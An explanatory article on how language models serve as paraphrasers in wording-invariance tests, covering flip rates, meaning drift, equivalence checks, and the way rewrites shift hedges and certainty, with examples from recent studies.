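# Language models as paraphrasers in consistency and invariance tests

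## What is a paraphrase test, and why do language models write the paraphrases?

A paraphrase test checks whether a judgment depends on the wording of a text as well as its content. The tester rewords a text in a way that should preserve its meaning, then asks for a judgment of each version. If the judgment changes, the wording may be responsible. Researchers run these tests on people and on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In most recent tests, a language model also does the rewording, so its mistakes affect the results.

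Some notation helps. Let x be the source text, the text before rewording, and p the paraphraser, the language model that rewords it, so that p(x) is the reworded version. Let J be the verdict of the subject, meaning the model or person under test. The tester expects

J(x) = J(p(x))

provided that p changed the wording and nothing else. Nearly all the difficulty sits in that proviso. When the two verdicts differ, the tester knows that something about the two presentations differed, but not yet what.

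### Prompts, answers and arguments

The source text is most often a prompt, the question or instruction that someone gives to a model. In *PSF-Med*, a collection of questions about chest X-rays, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) describe a model that might answer no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and yes to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" Both terms name the same condition, so one of the answers must be wrong.

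The source text can also be an answer, in which case the test examines whoever grades it. Researchers now routinely use language models as graders, or model judges, and *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for testing them. One of its tests rewords a school pupil's essay and checks that the judge still awards the expected mark from 1 to 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, gave the expected mark for 40% of the essays, though cost had limited the sample to ten. The toolkit also contains the opposite test, which rewrites an answer so that it deserves a different grade. Only this test would expose a judge that gave every answer the same mark, because such a judge would look perfectly stable under paraphrase.

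Finally, a paraphrase test can measure how people respond to an argument. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, collected paragraphs in which British adults defended a political opinion, and showed readers these paragraphs alongside AI versions that the writers had been free to edit. Even when the model was given the writer's full paragraph and told only to "rewrite" it, readers' ratings of the writer and the opinion moved by an average of 4.8 points on 0-to-100 scales. That study compares average ratings. Testing the same person twice is awkward, because people remember what they have just read. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave reworded grading instructions to ten human annotators as well as to models, and made sure no annotator rated the same item under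 two wordings in a row.

### From word lists to language models

Rewording by hand is slow, and the earlier ways of automating it worked badly. Programs replaced words one at a time, using fixed rules, lists of related words or a smaller language model's predictions. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, asked people to assess the output of four such techniques and found that 44% of the test cases were false alarms, because the program had changed the meaning and a changed verdict was therefore not evidence of inconsistency. In one case, a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in after it was "100% charged" became a question about an iPhone "100% indicted", and other outputs were barely English.

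The alternative to using a language model was to pay people to write the paraphrases. In *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023) repeated an earlier project in which online workers had rephrased customers' questions to a bank, but used ChatGPT instead, at about one six-hundredth of the price. ChatGPT used a wider vocabulary than the workers given the same basic instructions (1,218 distinct words against 946) and more varied sentence structures. One author read every paraphrase and found none that had lost the meaning. About 5% were odd in style, usually because they were too formal.

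That clean record should be read with some caution, because Cegin and colleagues wanted training examples for software that sorts questions by topic. "At what moment do the bank employees arrive to commence their workday?" is an acceptable way to ask about opening hours for that purpose, but it would be a poor one in a paraphrase test. Staff usually arrive before the doors open, so the two questions usually have different answers.

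The low cost of paraphrasing with language models made much larger tests possible. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) produced 264,761 paraphrases of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions, a task they judged impossible to do by hand. Some researchers still prefer a more mechanical method. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) machine-translated a political questionnaire into German and back, partly to limit the researchers' discretion over the wording.

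### From instruction to flip rate

A typical test begins with an instruction to the paraphraser. Lunardi and colleagues, for example, told OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each text five times while "preserving the original meaning and avoiding negations". An equivalence check then filters out paraphrases that changed the meaning. The tester presents the source text and the remaining paraphrases to the subject separately, and counts how often the verdict changes.

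Studies differ most in how they check that paraphrases are equivalent. Lunardi and colleagues relied largely on indirect signs, such as similar accuracy on the first and last paraphrase of each question, and acknowledged that their paraphrases needed further validation. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) were stricter in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They discarded candidates that shared too many words with the source text, asked a model judge whether the two questions sought exactly the same information, and then used a separate program to check that each question logically implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and agreed in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset, that the two questions asked the same thing. A remaining weakness is that GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, served as the model judge and was also one of the 13 models tested.

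The usual result is a flip rate, the share of items on which the verdict changes between source text and paraphrase. For N source texts with one paraphrase each,

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[J(xᵢ) ≠ J(p(xᵢ))]

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a changed verdict and 0 otherwise. With several paraphrases per text the tester has to choose what to count. Suppose that one paraphrase out of four changes the answer. As *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, the item contributes 100% if the tester counts questions with any flip at all, and 25% if the tester counts pairs. Published flip rates are therefore hard to compare without the definition beside them. The measure is also coarse. A model whose probability of answering yes falls from 95% to 85% has reacted to the rewording, but its answer is still yes and no flip appears.

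A model's average accuracy can also stay steady while individual answers flip. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording usually changed overall accuracy by no more than five percentage points, even though the answers to up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong. The gains and losses largely cancelled out.

### A worked case: the ProtectionBench check

A small paraphrase test in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the whole procedure. The paper's benchmark, ProtectionBench, has 285 prompts built on 34 basic situations. In each prompt, a person or animal at little risk and an object at greater risk face the same event, and the model must say which it would deal with first. For example, a dog stands in five centimeters of water, and an e-book reader has just fallen in beside it. Nine models chose the person or animal in 7% to 79% of their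 answers, while four human raters never did. The paraphrase test checked whether this pattern depended on the prompts' wording.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, rewrote each prompt once. It was told to keep the person or animal, the object, the physical conditions, the numbers and the order of the two options, and not to add hazards, statements about risk, moral rules or a third option. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then compared each rewrite with its source without seeing each other's verdict. They judged whether it kept the meaning and the task's constraints, read as natural English and changed the wording substantially. A rewrite that either model rejected on any criterion was excluded rather than repaired. This left 262 prompts, covering all 34 situations. The researchers read 50 of them and found no edit that changed the meaning.

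In the printed example, a spaniel in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolor are both out in the rain. The source text opens with the dog, while the paraphrase opens with the rain and mentions the painting before the dog. The paraphrase also changes "lead the dog under an awning" to "guide the dog beneath an awning".

Four of the nine models answered each paraphrase four times, and the authors compared these answers with those already collected for the source texts.

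| Model | Answers choosing the person or animal: source text → paraphrase | Change in points (95% interval) | Prompts with at least one such answer: source text → paraphrase | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.69% → 11.74% | −2.96 (−6.30 to +0.28) | 36.64% → 30.92% | −5.73 (−11.89 to +0.84) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.37% → 19.47% | +2.10 (−4.82 to +9.06) | 40.08% → 40.08% | 0.00 (−8.55 to +8.56) |
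| Kimi K3 | 16.70% → 15.65% | −1.05 (−5.64 to +3.78) | 38.55% → 33.21% | −5.34 (−12.90 to +2.53) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.63% → 73.00% | −5.63 (−22.27 to +9.78) | 84.35% → 81.30% | −3.05 (−19.92 to +12.89) |

Every interval includes zero, and Li and colleagues conclude that they detected no statistically reliable shift in these four models. They take this as evidence that the models are robust to the rewrites tested, but say it does not show that arbitrary rewording has no effect.

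Their restraint is justified, because the interval for Jev includes a fall of 22 points, so the check could have missed a large effect. The check also reports changes in overall rates, although it could have reported flips on individual prompts. With each wording, GLM 5.3 Flash chose the person or animal at least once on 105 of the 262 prompts, but the published figures do not show whether these were the same 105. The two sets of answers were also labeled differently. GPT-5.6 Terra alone classified the free-text answers to the paraphrases, whereas two other models had classified the answers to the source texts, with further review where they disagreed.

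### Why a verdict flips

Some of the flips that a paraphrase test finds may be chance. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a different verdict on a second run. Subasic and colleagues set that randomness almost to zero, ran identical prompts five times and still got identical judgments only 89.8% of the time. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models to assign blame in 2,939 personal disputes from an online forum. Small surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. But verdicts also changed on 4–13% of the disputes when the models were rerun on the same text, so the 7.5% alone doesn't show that the edits had an effect. The natural comparison for any such result is the rerun baseline, which is the flip rate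 when the same text is repeated.

Other flips reflect real sensitivity to wording, which is what the test is meant to measure. The rest come from meaning drift, where the paraphraser changes what the text says while trying to preserve it. The two are easy to confuse. In one pair from Subasic and colleagues, a model judge had to decide whether a chatbot's response was "understandable" in the original wording, and whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend" in the paraphrase. A response that makes sense only on a second reading is understandable but not easy to comprehend, so a judge that answers yes to the first question and no to the second may be reading both correctly.

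Reasonable people could disagree about whether some changes affect only the wording or also the content. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a model retell the same disputes from another point of view or without the forum's usual phrasing, 24.3% of verdicts flipped, well above the rerun figures. Two reviewers audited 100 of the edited disputes, of all types, and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict. But a first-person story comes from an interested party, and a listener might reasonably take that into account. Whether the narrator's position counts as wording or content depends on what the tester thinks the verdict should be based on.

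When a model changes its answer after a question is edited, the change alone does not show what caused it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question and left the gender as it was, the rate was 14.1%. Without this comparison, the first result would look like gender bias.

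### False alarms and false clearances

A false alarm occurs when the tester reports sensitivity to wording, but the paraphrase changed the content and the subject was right to answer differently. Suppose a customer asks a shop assistant whether the shop opens on Saturday, and the assistant says yes. A tester rewords the question as "Are you open all weekend?" and the assistant says no, because the shop closes on Sunday. The answers differ, but they are consistent. Huang and colleagues define this formally, where p(x) is the paraphrase of x, g gives the correct verdict and J gives the subject's verdict. A false alarm requires that g(p(x)) ≠ g(x) and J(p(x)) = g(p(x)), meaning that the right answer changed and the subject gave the new right answer. This definition works well for exam questions, but moral disputes and political opinions often have no agreed g, so the tester has to argue that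 the content stayed the same without a correct answer to appeal to.

A false clearance is the opposite error. The verdict stays the same, so the tester concludes that wording does not matter, but every paraphrase kept the feature that was swaying the subject. For example, suppose an employer favors applicants with polished, formal cover letters. A tester rewords one letter five times, keeping it equally polished, and the employer offers an interview every time. The employer might have rejected a clumsy version with the same facts. This error is plausible when a model does the rewording, since Cegin and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT avoided slang and ungrammatical forms.

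An equivalence check does not prevent false clearances, because it looks for differences in meaning between the source text and the paraphrase, and a false clearance comes from something the two share. The ProtectionBench check has a small gap of this kind. Its instruction kept the two options in their original order, which was a sensible way to hold the task constant, but if the order influences a model's choice, it did so in all 262 paraphrases as well.

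## How far does the meaning move when a model is asked only to reword?

A paraphraser can change the meaning of an argument at many points, because an argument contains many claims and depends on the links between them. The most detailed study of what models do to arguments is *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, in which Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) conclude that models alter what people meant even when asked only to correct grammar. Their evidence that the style changes is strong, but their evidence that the meaning changes is weaker because it rests on a few examples and on a measure that mixes meaning with style.

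### Eighty-six essays and five instructions

The essays come from *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022), a collection built to study how people revise. Eighty-six people, mostly students at two universities in Pittsburgh, read the same article about self-driving cars, and each wrote a newspaper opinion piece for or against them. A few days later, each writer received an expert's comments on the draft and revised it. The writing took place in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so the revisions show what people did without a chatbot.

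Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to three small commercial models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and compared the results with the writers' own second drafts. They tested each model with five separate instructions: revise the essay generally, make a "minimal" edit, correct the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it. They ran each instruction with and without the expert's comments.

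Only the minimal and grammar edits are relevant to paraphrasing, since the other three invite new material. The label "minimal" is misleading. The paper describes this edit as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which is close to a request for a paraphrase. The grammar prompt was "Revise this essay for grammar". Lunardi and colleagues and the ProtectionBench check both included an instruction to preserve the meaning. Neither prompt here did, so a tester who includes one might see less drift than this study found.

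### Large changes in style

The models replaced far more of the vocabulary than the writers did. Abdulhai and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. It is 0 when the frequencies are identical and rises as they differ more. The writers' own revisions scored around 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku, which distorted the essays least, averaged 0.476 when it made general revisions with the expert's comments. With the same comments, the three models' "minimal" edits averaged between 0.570 and 0.616.

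The models also changed grammar and tone. Their minimal edits contained 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns than the first drafts, while the writers' revisions typically changed the use of any part of speech by less than 5%. The researchers measured emotional language by counting words from a standard list that links English words to emotions. The models' general revisions raised the density of positive words by 37–54% and of negative words by 24–38%, while the writers' revisions made little difference to either.

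Some of this is harmless in a paraphrase test, where the paraphraser is supposed to change the words. Losing pronouns is more worrying. "I would not buy one" is a statement of a personal decision, while "consumers may hesitate to buy one" is a prediction about other people, and a reader could reasonably respond to the two sentences differently.

The human comparison is also limited because the writers were revising their essays, so they could keep most of their sentences and add new ones. Someone asked to paraphrase a whole essay would replace much more of its vocabulary, but the study has no such group. It shows that models rewrite more heavily than people revise, but not whether they paraphrase less faithfully than people do.

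### Changed conclusions

In one example, a grammar edit by Claude Haiku clearly changed the writer's meaning. The writer had argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so America was perhaps not ready for them. The edited version said that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages, but that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit also dropped the word "perhaps". Anyone asked whether the writer thinks the advantages outweigh the disadvantages should answer differently after reading the edited version.

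Other examples in the paper are less dramatic. One skeptical writer concluded that self-driving cars would hinder society more than help it. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit limited that judgment to "the near term" and recommended continued testing. Its minimal edit replaced the judgment with a claim that the cars presented serious trade-offs, but kept the preference for improving human-driven cars. In an essay that supported the technology, the minimal edit changed a price of up to $100,000 to "tens of thousands of dollars". But the minimal edit of another essay kept the writer's conclusion that they were wary of self-driving cars and would not buy one.

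Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed the writer's conclusion, even in minimal and grammar edits, but they give examples and no count. Without a count, a tester can't tell whether a paraphraser changes one conclusion in a hundred, which is few enough for it to be usable, or a third of them, which is too many.

The expert's comments make the examples harder to interpret. Kashefi and colleagues quote one telling a writer that the essay's "sequence of ideas is inconsistent", a problem that correcting grammar can't fix. The writers responded to such comments by changing the content too. One first draft weighed both sides and ended with the writer wary of self-driving cars. In the second draft, the same writer argued that society should not popularize them and added points about lost jobs and inattentive passengers. GPT-5 mini's general revision of that first draft instead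 supported the technology's continued development. The model probably misjudged what the writer wanted to say, but it was revising an argument rather than paraphrasing it.

### The rise in neutral essays

The paper does count conclusions, but in an experiment separate from the editing study. One hundred people in the United States wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had no access to a language model, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 used the model lightly or not at all and 27 relied on it heavily. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the people without a model.

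The model often wrote the essay, so this result is not evidence about paraphrasing. In one sample conversation, the participant asked for an introduction and then each further paragraph, and assembled the replies. There was no earlier draft whose meaning the model could have changed. The participant had supplied the balanced thesis that people need some money but money alone cannot make them happy. Participants also chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have held different views from the start.

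### What embedding distance measures

The main quantitative evidence of changed meaning in the editing study is a measure of distance. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content tend to get similar vectors. A common way to compare two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Abdulhai and colleagues embedded every draft and then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to plot the drafts on a flat map. An arrow joins each first draft to its revision. The writers' arrows are short and point in many directions. The models' arrows are longer and nearly parallel, and they end in an area of the map that contains no human essays.

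How far the essays moved depended heavily on the instruction. Without the expert's comments, grammar edits shifted the essays by 0.039 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, as measured with the embedding model MiniLM. The "minimal" edits shifted them by 0.347 and 0.240, five to nine times as far.

Giving the models comments on how to revise the essay also increased the shift from grammar edits. Abdulhai and colleagues state on their project page that models shift the meaning more than human editors do "even when prompted only to introduce grammar edits". But when measured with a second embedding model, the grammar edits by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini produced shifts of 0.033 and 0.042 with the comments and only 0.012 and 0.013 without them, so about two-thirds of the shift appeared only with the comments. The minimal edits shifted the essays a long way with or without them.

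It is still unclear how much of any shift is a change of meaning, because embeddings also respond to vocabulary and tone, and the same edits changed both. If the models share a formal, impersonal style, that style alone could produce parallel arrows on the map. It could also explain why the arrows end where no human essay lies, since the map shows whatever varies most among the drafts. To separate style from meaning, the researchers would need essays that people had reworded in a formal style without changing any claim. If those essays moved just as far, the distance would mostly reflect style.

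Distance can also miss a real change in meaning, because exchanging two nouns can reverse a conclusion while leaving nearly every word in place. The clearest reversal in the paper, the one about advantages and disadvantages, came from a grammar edit, and grammar edits produced the smallest shifts.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, found the same weakness when they compared general-purpose similarity measures with a more exact check of the damage models did while editing documents. Embeddings tended to score damaged documents as close to the originals because the documents still looked similar overall. Among documents whose length had changed by no more than 20%, one embedding measure had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the exact check.

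*Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of number. It studies models that translate mathematical statements into a formal language. It reports typical cosine similarities of 62–78% between reworded statements and reference versions, and treats them as confirmation that the rewording preserved the meaning. But replacing "some even number" with "every even number" changes only one word and can make a true statement false. Until someone checks which similarity scores go with changes in meaning, a score of 70% can't support either conclusion.

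### Counting altered claims

A more direct method is to list the claims in the source text and in the paraphrase, then compare the lists. The tester can count the claims that were dropped, added, or kept in a different form. Unlike a distance, this comparison shows what changed, so the tester can decide whether it matters to the question.

People could do the counting with the method of Kashefi and colleagues, whose annotators matched the sentences of successive drafts, marked each change as an addition, deletion or modification, and recorded its purpose. They classed replacing "China" with "North Korea" as an example as a change of evidence, and replacing "China" with "mainland China" as added precision. Their scheme separates changes to the main ideas from changes to the surface, a distinction that embedding distance blurs. Annotators could code the models' drafts of the same essays in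 the same way.

*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a study of software that predicts whether a conference will accept a paper, includes an instruction that is a good guide to what should count as a change in meaning. The instruction allows an edit only if the claims keep their strength and scope and the numbers, citations and evidence stay the same. It also forbids turning an aim into an achievement, such as changing "we set out to halve the error rate" to "we halved the error rate".

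Claim counts would also show how the risk grows with length. Suppose that a paraphraser alters each claim with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that a text with n claims contains at least one alteration is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 2%, a short question with one claim has a 2% chance of drift, while an essay with 25 claims has a 40% chance. A model that rarely changes the meaning of short exam questions may therefore often change the meaning of essays.

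*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an audit of 400 paraphrased test questions, in which 13 (3.25%) contained different numbers from the source and another six broke off mid-sentence. Counting altered numbers misses subtler changes. In one math problem, the source said that someone had five pen pals and stopped writing to two, while the paraphrase referred to "the remaining 3". The correct answer had not changed, but the paraphraser had already done one of the steps.

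*Say It Another Way* (2025) reports that the share of paraphrases with errors of meaning ranged from 0% to 53% across ten sets, so the rate in one set-up is a poor guide to the rate in another.

Laban and colleagues provide the best measurements for long documents. They asked 19 models to make an edit and then, in a separate session, to undo it. One task was to split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense and then merge them again. A perfect editor would restore the original. To check, the researchers wrote programs that extract the contents of 52 kinds of document and compare them with the original item by item. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply.

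After one edit and its reversal, the three best models had lost about 3–6% of the content. After ten such round trips (20 steps), the average loss was 25%. Longer documents lost more even after the first reversal, when GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 out of 100 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) but 90.1 on those of about 10,000. In weaker models most of the damage was missing content, while in the strongest it was mostly content that was present but wrong, which a reader is less likely to notice.

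About 80% of the total loss came from occasional drops of at least ten points at once. Real errors may therefore be less independent than the formula assumes, damaging fewer texts but each one more severely. A tester who reads a small sample could easily miss the damaged texts.

These figures do not give a drift rate for paraphrasing. Laban and colleagues tested restructuring and conversion, and left out changes of style because nobody can reliably undo them. The models they tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. Their method and the warning about length still apply to paraphrasing. None of these studies counts the claims in a reworded argument, the figure missing from Abdulhai and colleagues' work.

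### Kinds of drift and when they matter

A tester who finds that a paraphrase has altered a claim still has to decide whether the change could justify a different verdict. Suppose the source text reads: "The café terrace should close at ten on weeknights. Neighbors have complained about noise, although the owner has offered to put up a screen." The subject has to judge how well the writer argues for closing the terrace at ten on weeknights.

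| Kind of drift | Paraphrase | Does it justify a changed verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Added claim | "The café terrace should shut at ten on weeknights. Neighbors say the noise keeps their children awake, although the owner has offered to install a screen." | Yes. The complaint is now more serious. |
| Deleted claim | "The café terrace should shut at ten on weeknights, because neighbors have complained about noise." | Yes. The alternative to closing has gone. |
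| Changed scope | "The café terrace should shut at ten every night. Neighbors have complained about noise, although the owner has offered to install a screen." | Yes. The same evidence now has to support a stricter rule. |
| Changed stance | "Shutting the café terrace at ten on weeknights is one option. Neighbors have complained about noise, although the owner has offered to install a screen." | Yes. The writer no longer argues for closing. |
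| Changed emphasis | "The owner has offered to install a screen, but neighbors have complained about noise. The café terrace should shut at ten on weeknights." | Usually not. The proposal and the reasons are the same. |

Drift in meaning matters when it affects something the question asks about. If the subject only had to say whether neighbors had complained, the right answer would be yes for all five paraphrases, so none of the changes would excuse a different answer.

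Changes of scope are easy to miss because a single ordinary word can cause them. *LGMT* (2026), a paper on testing how models reason, gives the example of a model that must say whether "I own a car" follows from "My car has four wheels". It does, but if a paraphraser replaces "car" with "vehicle" in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows, because the vehicle could be a quad bike. The model changed its answer from "yes" to "unknown", which a simple flip rate would record as an inconsistency.

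Changes of emphasis are the hardest to classify, since a paraphrase test often aims to find out whether emphasis sways the subject. Some also convey a judgment. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025), a study of how models assess risks for different groups of people, lists as a valid paraphrase a change from revenue "dropped by 15 percent" to revenue "only dropped 15 percent". The figure is the same, so a subject asked how far revenue fell should give the same answer. But "only" suggests that the writer considers the drop small, so a subject asked how worried the writer sounds could reasonably answer differently.

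Drift can also make a subject look more consistent than it is. If a paraphraser deletes the owner's offer of a screen and the subject's rating stays the same, the result is counted as a stable verdict, although the subject may have overlooked the change. Removing drifted paraphrases can therefore raise the flip rate as well as lower it.

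## What happens to hedges and caveats?

A paraphrase can keep every claim in a text and still change how sure the writer sounds. Suppose the source reads, "In a six-week trial at one firm, workers with standing desks reported less back pain, so the desks may help." A paraphraser returns, "A six-week trial at one firm showed that standing desks relieve workers' back pain."

The paraphrase keeps the trial, the desks and the direction of the result, but changes "may help" to "relieve". If the subject is asked whether the writer claims that the desks work, the right answer is no for the source text and yes for the paraphrase. A manager deciding whether to buy desks for the whole office could also reasonably hold back after reading the source and go ahead after reading the paraphrase. A paraphrase test would record either change as a flip, wrongly suggesting that the subject is inconsistent.

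"May" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim. "At one firm" is a different kind of caveat that limits the claim's scope, meaning the people or circumstances it covers. A second paraphrase, "Standing desks relieve back pain", drops both, so a reader might assume the finding covers nurses and bus drivers.

### Measuring a change in certainty

The fullest study of what models do to hedges is by Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They use the term certainty distortion for a change in expressed certainty during a rewrite that is meant to preserve meaning. If c(x) stands for how certain a text sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change for one source text is

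δ = c(p(x)) − c(x)

δ is positive when the paraphraser raised the certainty and negative when it lowered it. The distortion rate is the share of pairs with a nonzero δ, so it measures how often certainty changes but not by how much.

Scoring each text separately worked badly. One existing classifier gave a sentence beginning "These examples demonstrate" a certainty score of 0.989 and a version beginning "These examples definitively prove" a score of 0.998, which left almost no room to register the difference. Belem and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts directly. The model received them as Text A and Text B, with no indication of which was the original, and chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It judged each pair twice, with the order of the texts swapped. If one verdict was for the original and the other for the paraphrase, they counted the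 pair as unchanged.

The source texts were 397 one-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences expressed uncertainty and half sounded certain. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings for the *New York Times* and the X-ray sentences in simpler language for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty differed from the source.

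| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | X-ray: paraphrase | X-ray: simpler language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Belem and colleagues suggest that the scientific findings fared worse because the models' training data contained many similar claims, so the models default to familiar phrasings, and that they have fewer such phrasings for an observation about one patient. The prompts could also explain the difference. The prompt for scientific paraphrases included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, but the prompt for X-ray paraphrases did not. A model that can't reuse "may be associated with" has to replace it, and few replacements are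 exactly as strong. Discarding paraphrases that share too many words with the source, as Faghih and colleagues did, also favors paraphrases that reword hedges.

### Up more often than down

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 were exceptions. On the scientific findings, both raised and lowered certainty about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama 3.3 lowered it more often than it raised it.

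These ratios combine the two tasks in each field, which hides a difference between the tasks that matters to testers. In scientific paraphrasing alone, the five models together raised the certainty of 26.7% of sentences and lowered that of 23.9%, so the errors were almost evenly split. The upward bias was much stronger in the news versions, where the models raised the certainty of 39.7% of sentences and lowered that of 24.6%.

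Some drift toward moderate certainty would be natural, because sentences at either extreme have more room to move toward the middle than away from it. To allow for this, Belem and colleagues ranked the source sentences by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50–75% of the most tentative scientific sentences, but lowered that of only 20–50% of the firmest. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also raised the certainty of about 20% of the already firm sentences. In one case, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

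### Repeated rewriting, larger models and longer texts

If a model paraphrases its own paraphrase, the errors can accumulate. Belem and colleagues ran chains of five rounds and compared each result with the original sentence. For the scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. For the X-ray sentences, the share with raised certainty kept growing, rising from 20% after one round to 40% after five for Claude Haiku 4.5, while the share with lowered certainty stayed almost flat. In one chain, a report that there "could be" small collections of fluid around the lungs changed to say that they "may be present", and then that they "are present". A tester who wants five paraphrases should therefore make each one from the source text.

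Using a larger model is a less dependable remedy. In the news task, the distortion rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4 (46.1%) did no better than GPT-5.4 nano (44.3%). In X-ray paraphrasing, the two Claude models were almost level, at 29.1% and 27.4%, and GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate, 11.1%. The experiments ran from March to May 2026 and don't cover models released since.

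The rates were much lower when the models rewrote whole documents. The models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims in 500 scientific abstracts and 2–5% of the sentences in 800 X-ray reports. This is partly because most sentences in an X-ray report are plain descriptions with no hedge to lose. The rates are per claim, so the chance of at least one change in a whole abstract is higher. The judge compared only claims it found in both texts, so it did not count hedged claims that the model dropped. In the abstracts, increases in certainty outnumbered decreases by between 3 and 11 to one. Belem and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because they have not checked this version of the judge against human readers.

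### How much of the distortion is real?

Readers often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. When 129 people compared 240 of the sentence pairs, their agreement was about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The model judge's rank correlation with the average human opinion was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator. That is a fair reason to use the judge in place of a single annotator, but weaker evidence that any particular paraphrase is distorted, because many pairs may have no settled answer.

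The headline rates also give slight differences the same weight as clear ones. When Belem and colleagues counted only the news rewrites that the judge rated "clearly" more or less certain, the range fell from 44–75% to 4–16%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. How much a slight difference matters depends on the subject's task. A change from "may" to "could" is unlikely to alter a yes-or-no verdict, but it might move a rating on a 100-point scale.

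Some of the differences are probably the judge's mistakes. In an early trial, it compared 100 pairs designed to be equally certain and consistently rated one as more certain in 13 of them. Ordinary paraphrases differ from their originals by more words than those pairs did, so the judge may make more mistakes on them. An older classifier, trained on human ratings, found distortion in 25–36% of the scientific paraphrases. That is lower than the judge's 37.5–64% but still a large share, and this classifier has trouble detecting increases in certainty.

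It is also unclear whether people would do better. The scientific findings were paired with journalists' news sentences about the same results, and the judge found changed certainty in 23.9% of those sentences. But the journalists were writing articles, with their own aims and extra information. Belem and colleagues did not have people paraphrase the same sentences under the same instructions, so their study shows that models distort certainty, but not that they distort it more than people would.

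A second study reached a similar result without a model judge. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) sorted phrases that doctors use to express certainty or doubt, such as "no evidence of", "likely", "possible" and "unclear", into five levels. They used fixed rules to find 9,184 medical conditions or findings attached to such phrases in 1,200 hospital documents. Three models rewrote the documents for patients, with instructions not to change the meaning. The rewrites left out more than half of these conditions and findings. Of those that remained, only 34–39% kept the original level of certainty, 43–45% appeared as definite statements, and about 1–2% shifted toward greater doubt.

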